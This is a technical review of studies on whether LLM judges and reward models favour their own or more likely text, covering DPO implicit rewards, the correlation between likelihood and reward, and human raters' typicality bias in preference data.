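In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) tested 20 scorers based on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and a Cohere model. The same models summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections, and every scorer rated every model's summaries. Scorers tended to give their highest ratings to summaries from their own underlying model. This effect was strongest when the scorer and the summarising model also matched in size and training data. It was weaker when the scorer compared a summary with a human-written one instead of with the article alone.

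The higher scores might have reflected better writing, so Liu and colleagues also looked at summaries that humans had rated. The bias appeared there too, and none of the scorers correlated strongly with the human ratings. They did not consider the correlations conclusive because they had only about 100 rated summaries per model. Most BARTScore and GPTScore variants also gave longer summaries higher scores, so some of the differences between models reflect length.

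He and colleagues found the same bias in GPT-2 perplexity. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia, let each write continuations, and scored these with the original models. Lower perplexity counts as better:

| Scoring model | Text from GPT-2 small | Text from GPT-2 medium | Text from GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 24.35 | 24.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 23.20 | 17.48 | 19.06 |
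| GPT-2 large | 22.87 | 18.56 | 15.04 |
| OPT-2.7B (another model family) | 24.24 | 19.08 | 17.20 |

Larger models usually write better, and OPT's scores match this. GPT-2 small's scores, however, ranked text from a model of its own size first and text from the large model last. He et al. did not collect human ratings of these texts, so the true order is an assumption.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) extends this explanation to language models prompted to give ratings, and suggests that they too in effect equate quality with likelihood. But a model's preference for its own text doesn't prove this. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the question, and would choose another model's wrong answer just as readily. After they accounted for this, only 51% of the examples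 in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

### Subtracting a reference model's likelihood

Some scorers use likelihood in a different way, by comparing the log-probabilities that two models give the same text. The idea comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF goal of high reward with a KL penalty of weight β. Let $\pi$ be the policy that achieves the best trade-off for a reward $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The probability that $\pi$ gives an answer is the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

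$$r(x, y) = \beta \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The rest is the implicit reward, which is the answer's log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the reference model, all multiplied by β. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the model directly. The tuned model and its reference model can then serve together as a reward model.

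The subtraction can reverse the order that likelihood alone would give, as in this made-up example with β = 0.1:

| | Generic answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −40 |
| Log-probability, tuned model | −21 | −36 |
| Difference | −1 | +4 |
| Implicit reward | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The tuned model still assigns the generic answer about three million times the probability of the specific one. But the specific answer has the higher implicit reward, because preference training raised its probability. The calculation resembles the mutual-information correction that Li and colleagues used to discourage dull chatbot replies, except that the reference model here also receives the prompt.

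Repetition has less effect on a score that subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. If the reference model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.95 and the tuned model gives it 0.96, the token adds only about 0.01 to the difference. In a mean log-probability, the same token would pull the average up towards zero.

The score can still depend on likelihood after the subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. That includes a reward that rises with the reference model's likelihood. If labellers consistently chose the more likely answer, DPO would make likely answers even more likely, and the implicit reward would be higher for those answers.

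*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested implicit rewards alongside ordinary reward models. Each prompt in the benchmark has a better and a worse answer, and a scorer succeeds when it gives the better answer the higher score. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model trained with DPO, scored 76.1 overall, while the best ordinary reward model scored 89.0. The gap was larger on older collections of human preferences, where the two models scored 52.8% (close to chance) and 74.3%. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) examines why implicit rewards carry over less well to new data. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench's harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

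When developers have not released the reference model, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under realistic changes to their input, sets the reference probability to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is the tuned model's log-probability.

Accuracy appears to fall sharply without the subtraction. *SimPO* (2024), a paper on a rival to DPO, cites a finding that DPO-trained models rank preferred and rejected answers no better than chance by mean log-probability, even after extensive training. That is far below Tülu 2's score of 76.1 with the subtraction. The two results come from different answer pairs, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the subtraction contributes. Still, DPO trains only the difference between the models, so a preferred answer that started out much less likely than the rejected one can remain less likely after its probability rises.

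A model's likelihood can become a good preference score if the model is trained for that. SimPO uses the policy's mean log-probability as the reward during training and drops the reference model. It also requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The chance-level result therefore applies to models trained with DPO, not to every likelihood score.

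An ordinary reward model doesn't calculate either log-probability, so it doesn't subtract one from the other. If its hidden state encodes how predictable an answer is, nothing in the formula cancels that information out. Whether the score rises with predictability, falls with it, or does neither depends on which answers the labellers chose.

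## How closely reward model scores agree with likelihood

A reward model's formula does not tie its score to likelihood, so the first premise can only be tested by measurement. In the available measurements, the relation appears weak on ordinary text, and it is positive for some kinds of text and negative for others. The measurements also use different definitions of likelihood, and some test the premise only indirectly.

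### What "follow likelihood" can mean

A comparison between reward and likelihood involves at least four choices:

- Sum or mean. The sum falls with length, so a preference for long answers can look like a dislike of likely ones.
- One prompt or many. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when all answers went into one pool, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. A pooled correlation with likelihood could be inflated in the same way.
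- Whose likelihood. The probabilities can come from the reward model's own backbone, from the base model behind it or from an unrelated model. The choice may matter, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found the same split between words for agency and words for communion in the log-probabilities of Gemma and Llama models and in the scores of reward models built from them.
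- Raw or adjusted. Reward and likelihood may correlate only because both depend on length or quality.

Answer quality is the hardest confounder to control for. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that the log-probability of a model's answers often correlates with their correctness, but the strength and sign of the correlation depend on the dataset. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, base models showed negative correlations, often large ones, while models with further training showed small positive ones. A reward model that recognised correct solutions would therefore give likely answers higher scores in mathematics, even if likelihood itself had no effect on its scores.

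The most informative comparison is therefore between answers to the same prompt, of similar length and similar quality.

### Pairs of summaries

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes an early, fairly direct measurement of how closely reward scores agree with likelihood. The researchers trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then built reward models from them. They compared each reward model's scores with log-probabilities from the supervised summariser of the same size, which was the reward model's own backbone. The comparison used pairs of summaries of the same post, sampled from the same model at the same temperature, so differences in skill between models could not produce agreement.

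The table shows how often two scorers favoured the same summary. Reward and log-probability both come from the 6.7B models, and "length" is a scorer that always picks the longer summary. The standard errors in the first two columns of results are between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points.

| Writer of the summaries | Reward and log-probability | Labellers and log-probability | Reward and labellers | Length and log-probability |
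|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 61.5% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 27.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% | 26.4% |
| 6.7B model trained on human feedback | 44.7% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 30.4% |
| 6.7B supervised model (news articles) | 51.0% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 36.3% |

An agreement rate $a$ converts to a correlation of $2a - 1$, the share of pairs on which the two scores agree minus the share on which they disagree. For reward and log-probability, this gives 0.23, 0.09, −0.11 and 0.02. The correlation is weak in all four cases, and negative for the model that had already been trained against a reward model.

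Among the Reddit summaries, reward scores agreed most closely with log-probability on those written by the smallest model. A plausible reason is that weaker models make more outright mistakes, to which the larger language model assigns low probability and which readers also dislike. The labellers' agreement with log-probability fell in the same order across the models, which fits this explanation.

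Length hides part of the relation. Log-probability favoured the longer summary in only 26% to 30% of the Reddit pairs, as one would expect from a sum over tokens. The reward model favoured the longer summary in 54% to 60% of them, and in 65% of the news pairs. These opposite leanings pull the two scores apart. The standard formula for a partial correlation removes the effect of a third variable. With $R$ for reward, $L$ for log-probability and $n$ for length, it is

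$$\rho_{RL \cdot n} = \frac{\rho_{RL} - \rho_{Rn}\,\rho_{Ln}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{Rn}^2)(1-\rho_{Ln}^2)}}.$$

Applying it to the published agreement rates gives:

| Writer of the summaries | Reward, raw | Reward, adjusted for length | Labellers, raw | Labellers, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
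| 6.7B model trained on human feedback | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 6.7B supervised model (news articles) | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The adjustment is rough because it uses only which summary was longer, not by how much. Still, it suggests that at equal length the reward model modestly favoured likelier summaries when a supervised model had written them, but not when the model trained on human feedback had.

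A similar calculation gives an idea of how much shared quality could explain. Suppose that one summary in each pair is better, and that the labellers, the reward model and log-probability each pick it with some error rate, independently of one another. With $H$ for a labeller, the correlation between reward and log-probability should then be

$$\rho_{RL} = \frac{\rho_{RH}\,\rho_{LH}}{\rho_{HH}},$$

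where $\rho_{HH}$ is the correlation between two labellers. On the 1.3B model's summaries, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time, so $\rho_{HH}$ is 0.37. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.27, or an agreement rate of 63.3%, and the real rate was 61.5%. For the other three rows it predicts 54.1%, 46.8% and 47.7%, against real rates of 54.5%, 44.7% and 51.0%. Only the news articles show noticeably more agreement than predicted, and the standard errors are large enough for that gap to be chance.

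On these data, the reward model agreed with log-probability about as often as one would expect if it had learned only what the labellers liked. It could still favour likely text, because "better" in this calculation means whatever the labellers tended to choose, and they may themselves have preferred predictable wording.

The results also don't show that a reward model agrees more with its own backbone than with another language model. On the 1.3B model's summaries, the 1.3B reward model agreed with its own backbone's log-probability on 58.7% of pairs and with the larger model's on 58.8%. But the two language models agreed with each other on 92.7% of pairs, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference. Both came from the same laboratory and were trained on the same summaries. A test with unrelated language models would be more informative.

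These models are small by current standards. The summaries were short samples of ordinary text, so the agreement rates are weak evidence about extremely likely answers.

### Likelihood across languages

More recent reward models behave less consistently. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four of them the same answers in 23 languages and compared the scores with the answers' summed log-probability under each reward model's own backbone. The answers were the rejected ones from RewardBench, translated by professional human translators. Because the content is the same in every language, differences in answer quality should have little effect on comparisons between languages.

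Languages to which the backbone assigned lower probability tended to receive higher rewards, the opposite of what the first premise predicts. The rank correlation between a language's average reward and its average negative log-probability was between 0.35 and 0.67 for the four models, and statistically significant for three. For example, a reward model built on Llama scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

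The log-probabilities look doubtful, however. For one Llama backbone, Zhou and colleagues report an average negative log-probability of about 33.5 per token in English and 34.0 in Hebrew. Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only 11.8, and a working language model should get a far lower value than that on fluent text, so there is probably an error in the calculation. Because the value per token is almost constant, the sum mostly reflects the number of tokens, which is about 107 for the average English answer and 278 for the Hebrew one. The correlation may only mean that rewards were higher in languages that the tokeniser splits into more pieces.

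Zhou and colleagues also found a relationship in the same direction using measures of uncertainty that don't depend on token probabilities, such as the disagreement among the five scoring heads of one reward model. The finding that reward models give higher scores to some less familiar languages therefore seems sound. It has limited relevance to the likelihood trap, though, because a chatbot's candidate answers to a prompt are normally all in the same language.

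Comparisons within a language address the question more directly. For each language, Zhou and colleagues regressed reward on the summed negative log-probability. The table gives the number of languages, out of 23, in which likelier answers scored significantly higher, then the number in which less likely answers did.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0 / 3 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 23 | 1 / 2 |
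| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 16 |
| URM-Llama-8B | 16 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 23 |

The two reward models built on Llama gave likelier answers higher scores in chat and lower scores in reasoning and safety. The Qwen-based model gave less likely answers higher scores on both hard chat prompts and reasoning, in all 23 languages. Agreement across 23 languages is weaker evidence than it appears, because the languages share the same 100 or so items per category.

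Length again affects the summed log-probabilities, and each regression pools answers to different prompts. The results therefore can't establish that reward models favour either likely or unlikely text, but they are evidence against a simple rule that recent reward models give higher scores to text with higher log-probability.

The results for the Gemma-based model deserve somewhat more weight because its backbone's summed values were much lower (559 to 954 per answer, depending on the language), which makes them more believable. With all languages combined, log-probability accounted for about 9% of the variation in the model's scores on reasoning, where less likely answers scored higher, and for less than 2% in each of the other three categories.

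### Common words as answers

Single-word answers avoid the problem of length. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten open reward models by having each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

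The tokens with the highest rewards were not simply the most common ones. A small Gemma-based reward model ranked "LOVE" highest, and it ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above the more common "wonder". In chat models, by contrast, the most probable next tokens were mostly ones such as "The" and "A".

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward models scored each token as a complete answer, whereas the language model gave the probability that an answer begins with it. "The" has a high probability because many longer answers begin with it. Its probability as a complete answer should be tiny, because the text would also have to end right after it.

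The researchers then used a list of word frequencies in written and spoken English to test whether common words received higher rewards. They also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and this alone could raise the scores of common words when the question asks for something good, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a control for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

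| Question | Without control | With control for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains much of the effect for "best", but not for "worst". The results differ across three similar questions, which suggests that the effect depends on details of the prompt. Word frequency still seems to influence the scores somewhat, and the researchers suspect that this influence carries over from the pretrained models.

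Frequency measures how common a word is regardless of the question, so it corresponds to the $\log p(y)$ term in the split of likelihood described earlier. A reward model would come to favour generic answers through this term, so the result is more relevant than a correlation with total likelihood would be. But the link could have other causes. Rare words appear less often in preference data, so their scores may be less reliable, and an obscure word is often a worse answer to a simple question. One-word answers are also rare in reward model training data, so the effect may not carry over to full paragraphs.

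### The style of a particular model

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on full-length answers and took the answers' probabilities from ten chat models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used 2,400 prompts from real users, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The 4,800 answers came from a collection written by 24 language models.

For each answer, they divided the log-probability by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Bytes make the values comparable between models that split text into different tokens. They then subtracted the median value of the other nine models:

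$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log p_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x).$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that model $m$ finds the answer more likely than the other models do. Fein and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how closely the answer fits that model's style. The subtraction removes whatever likelihood the models have in common, as in this made-up example:

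| | Generic answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability per byte, model $m$ | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Median of the other models | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| $\Delta s_m$ | 0 | +0.10 |

Model $m$ assigns a much higher likelihood to the generic answer, yet the specific answer has the higher $\Delta s_m$. If all models assigned the same likelihood to generic text, a reward model could strongly favour such text and the correlations would not show it. The measure can detect a preference for one model's style, but it is unsuited to detecting a preference for likely text in general.

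Fein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between reward and $\Delta s_m$ for every combination of reward model and chat model:

| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | With its own backbone | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.20 |
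| DeBERTa | 0.10 | – | 0.18 | −0.23 |

The typical correlation is small. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in reward ranks associated with a model's style, is about 1% on average and about 14% for the largest correlation. The correlations stayed significant when the team changed the panel of models, used the mean instead of the median, or divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes.

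In every row, the highest correlation is with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none of the five reward models is built on it. The correlations with the reward models' own backbones are lower and in one case negative. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average, but the backbone evidently isn't the main source of the pattern here. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the chat models whose answers appear in the preference data. The analysis did not adjust for quality, so answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may instead have been better on average. It also pooled all prompts.

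The team hoped to correct biases of this kind without retraining. Their method takes two sets of answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and subtracts the average hidden state of one set from that of the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that represents the feature. Removing this direction from the hidden state $h$ before the scoring head changes the reward from $w^{\top}h$ to

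$$w^{\top}\big(h - (p^{\top}h)\,p\big) = w^{\top}h - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

This worked fairly well for length. Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

They classify sensitivity to a model's style as resistant to this correction, along with the tendency to reward agreement with the user. They argue that such features are entangled with genuine signs of quality and with one another, so removing a single direction may shift the bias or damage the useful part of the score. As separate evidence, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from the hidden states, removed the direction each classifier used, and trained a second classifier. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For style, the first classifier's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.85, depending on the reward model, compared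 with 0.84 to 1.00 for length.

This evidence for treating style as a separate class is thin. After the removal, the AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, which is close to chance and no worse than the 0.51 to 0.77 for length. The position of an answer in a list, which the team counts as correctable, started with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.94, much like those for style. The result also doesn't carry over to likelihood in general, so if a reward model did favour likely text, removing a single direction might or might not eliminate that preference.

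### A direct test of the first premise

A better experiment would use a recent reward model and several hundred prompts, each with many answers of varied length and quality. Researchers would record each answer's summed and mean log-probability under the reward model's backbone, the base model behind it and an unrelated model. They would then correlate reward with likelihood separately for each prompt, first without adjustment and then controlling for length and human quality ratings. A higher correlation with the backbone than with the unrelated model would suggest that the reward model's scores still reflected its own pretraining. The answers should also include greedy outputs and repetitive text, because ordinary samples rarely reach likelihoods high enough for quality to fall.

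Much of the data needed to compare reward with likelihood already exists. For the answers in *Artificial Hivemind*, it remains to correlate perplexity with reward while holding the human ratings constant. Fein and colleagues had to compute the ordinary log-probability per byte, $s_m$, before subtracting the median. Correlating their rewards with $s_m$ for each prompt would show whether five recent reward models favour likely text. With only two answers per prompt, though, the estimate for any single prompt would be crude.

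## What human raters contribute

A reward model that fitted its training labels perfectly would reproduce the preferences of the people who supplied them. If those people prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers, rewards will rise with likelihood, whatever the network retains from pretraining. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and reports finding it in several preference datasets. The paper shows convincingly that people's ratings rise with likelihood, but it is less certain that this is a bias, because a predictable answer may also be clearer.

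### A reward that contains likelihood

The team models the reward that labellers' choices imply as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, the likelier of two equally useful answers therefore has the higher reward. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the effect, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, because the preference belongs to the labellers and is not a sampling error.

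The reasons to expect a positive $\alpha$ come from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated contact (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge statements that are easy to process as truer and better (processing fluency).

### The test on HelpSteer

To estimate $\alpha$, the team needed ratings of overall usefulness and a stand-in for $r_{\text{true}}$. It took both from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

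Zhang, Yu and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's mean log-probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression that predicts which answer in a pair has the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between the answers' mean log-probabilities. The coefficient on this difference estimates $\alpha$. As a check, they repeated the regression on 28,283 pairs without requiring equal correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

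| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

Chance does not plausibly explain either estimate from pairs of equal correctness (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for both). In those pairs, an answer whose mean log-probability is one standard deviation above its rival's has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. The adjusted regressions have a smaller $\alpha$ but a larger odds ratio, which implies that likelihood gaps vary about twice as much across all pairs as across pairs of equal correctness.

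The equation multiplies $\alpha$ by the summed log-probability, but the regression uses the mean, so the estimates do not fit the equation as written. Two 100-token answers with mean log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.6 have sums that differ by 60. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, the equation would put the likelier answer 34 points ahead, and it would win practically every time, whereas the regression predicts that it wins 58% of the time. For answers of this length, the equivalent weight on the sum is about 0.0057.

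The regression also requires one answer in each pair to be rated more helpful, so it presumably leaves out ties. HelpSteer's 37,120 answers could form up to about 55,700 pairs, roughly twice the number in the larger regression. Ties should be especially common among answers of equal correctness, because helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.85. If ties were included, likelihood would matter less among equally correct answers than the 59% suggests.

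Finally, the answers were ordinary samples from one model. A term that rises steadily with log-probability may describe ratings well within the range these samples cover but fail for very likely text outside it, where Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found that ratings fall.

### Four more datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness rating. For four of them, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how often a base model gives the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset and five base models.

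| Dataset | Source of labels | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52.4% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 57.8% | 58.4% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% | 60.2% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 59.6% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.7% |

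All 20 rates are above 50%. With 2,500 pairs the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest rate, 51.6%, is compatible with chance. Only the first two of the four datasets rely entirely on human labels, and the effect is weakest for the summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found similarly weak agreement between labellers and log-probability.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), an earlier comparison, also found at most a loose relation between likelihood and human preference. When the models used as the starting point for preference training rank answers by likelihood, they rarely place preferred answers above rejected ones with high accuracy, whether or not the scores are adjusted for length. Many of these models had probably been trained on the preferred answers, which should have raised their accuracy.

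These rates are not adjusted for quality. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. If more likely responses also tend to be more correct, that alone could lift the rates above 50%. Length is a less likely explanation in this dataset because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.08.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The HelpSteer regression is the main evidence for a bias because it controls for correctness. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, raters score correctness by whether an answer is free of mistakes and covers everything the instruction required, so matching on correctness also removes some differences in completeness. It doesn't remove differences in coherence, which the guidelines define as being consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness.

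Suppose that clarity, $f$, also makes an answer more helpful, with weight $b$, and that among answers of equal correctness clarity rises by $\delta$ for each unit of mean log-probability. A regression that omits clarity will then estimate roughly

$$\hat{\alpha} \approx \alpha + b\,\delta.$$

If one point of clarity tripled the odds of the higher rating ($b = 1.1$) and $\delta$ were a quarter of a point, clarity would contribute 0.27, almost half of the 0.57. These values are invented, but a link between clarity and likelihood is plausible enough that other researchers rely on it. Wang and colleagues use perplexity under Llama 2 13B as an automatic measure of coherence, after checking that the model can tell texts from shuffled copies with at least 98.5% accuracy. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) selects training pairs with a large gap in mean log-probability, on the grounds that such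 a gap signals a clear difference in quality. Both papers treat as a sign of good writing what Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat as a bias.

The HelpSteer ratings also offer some support for the bias interpretation. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises the figure only to 73.0%. Rated coherence therefore seems unlikely to explain all of $\alpha$. But a five-point scale is coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators who compared two answers with the same helpfulness score showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. Answers with equal correctness ratings probably differ in correctness too.

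Matching answers on human correctness ratings could also make the estimate of $\alpha$ too low. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) warns that a confident or sophisticated style may lead annotators to believe that a text is accurate. Research on processing fluency suggests that text that is easy to read may have the same effect. If predictable wording raises the correctness rating itself, a predictable answer with a small mistake may receive the same rating as a less predictable answer with no mistakes. Matching on that rating would then hide part of the bias.

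Fluency is part of an answer's quality as well as a shortcut for judging it. Clear wording helps readers understand an answer at the first attempt, but familiar wording can also make them believe an answer without helping them. The size of the bias therefore depends on the definition of true usefulness. Measuring usefulness by correctness alone attributes every benefit of clear wording to $\alpha$.

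Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of what readers find familiar. *Clozing the Gap* (2026), a study of word predictability in reading research, notes that language models can predict words that average readers cannot, because the models have seen billions of examples and have perfect access to the preceding text. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026), which deals with official documents, points out that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to people. Ease of reading can't explain a preference for likely answers of that kind.

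### How to separate bias from quality

Researchers could start without collecting new data, because HelpSteer already contains ratings of coherence and verbosity. They could add these ratings and the answer's length to the regression and see how much of $\alpha$ remains. Length matters because longer answers tend to have a higher mean log-probability, and verbosity has a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness in this dataset.

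A stronger design would vary the wording and keep the content fixed. Writers would prepare two versions of each answer, with the same claims and length but one more predictable under a base model, and experts would check that both were equally accurate. Each reader in one group would use one version to complete a task or answer comprehension questions. Readers in a second group would see both versions and choose the more helpful one. If the first group did equally well with either version but the second group still preferred the more predictable one, that preference would be a bias. If the more predictable version also helped the first group more, the preference would be at least partly justified.

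Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) alters one feature of an answer at a time and compares how strongly human labels and reward model choices follow that feature. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks annotators' eyes as they compare answers, which could measure reading effort directly. In one of its examples, readers focused on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, but the answer containing it was still preferred.

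*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate quality from length. In its original comparisons, the better text was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and annotators picked it in 66.9% of cases. Its researchers then produced new versions with the length relation reversed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which annotators choose the better text before and after the reversal, a simple model gives

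$$Q = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} - 0.5, \qquad L = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2},$$

where $Q$ is the contribution of quality and $L$ that of length. The same calculation would work for likelihood. If annotators chose the better answer 70% of the time when it was the likelier one and 60% when it was the less likely one, quality would contribute 15 points and likelihood 5. But *JudgmentBench* cautions that $L$ is not pure bias, since longer texts may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change more than length. A test of likelihood would have the same problem without an independent measure of how well each version serves its readers.

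### Evidence from 2026

*Verbalized Sampling* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 with its central claim unchanged. The follow-up evidence comes from studies with other aims, none of which repeats the HelpSteer regression with better controls.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. They tended to prefer the paraphrases, especially for clarity and excitement, but disagreed about which versions seemed more trustworthy and authentic. Machine-written text is usually more predictable than human writing, so the result is consistent with a preference for likely text. However, the paraphrasing prompts often asked for clarity, so the raters may have rewarded a real improvement.

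*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines the stock phrase "rather than". People who rated answers for preference datasets favoured answers that contained it, and did so more consistently than language model judges. The effect was modest for each pair of answers, and the comparison controlled only for length. Four reward models also scored a sentence higher with a "rather than" clause than without one, but most of that gain came from the extra text, since another clause of the same length raised the score nearly as much.

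Zhang, Yu and colleagues present typicality bias as a central cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained chatbots to give nearly the same answer every time, but other researchers question how much of this sameness comes from preference data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers after each training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family. In the version trained to reason step by step, imitation of example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the preference training that followed removed another 4%. In the version trained on broader data, the losses were 38% and 23%. GPT models judged some of those preference pairs, so the 23% is not purely an effect of human taste. Part of the overall loss was desirable because wrong answers disappeared. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of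 the decline remained when only correct answers were counted.

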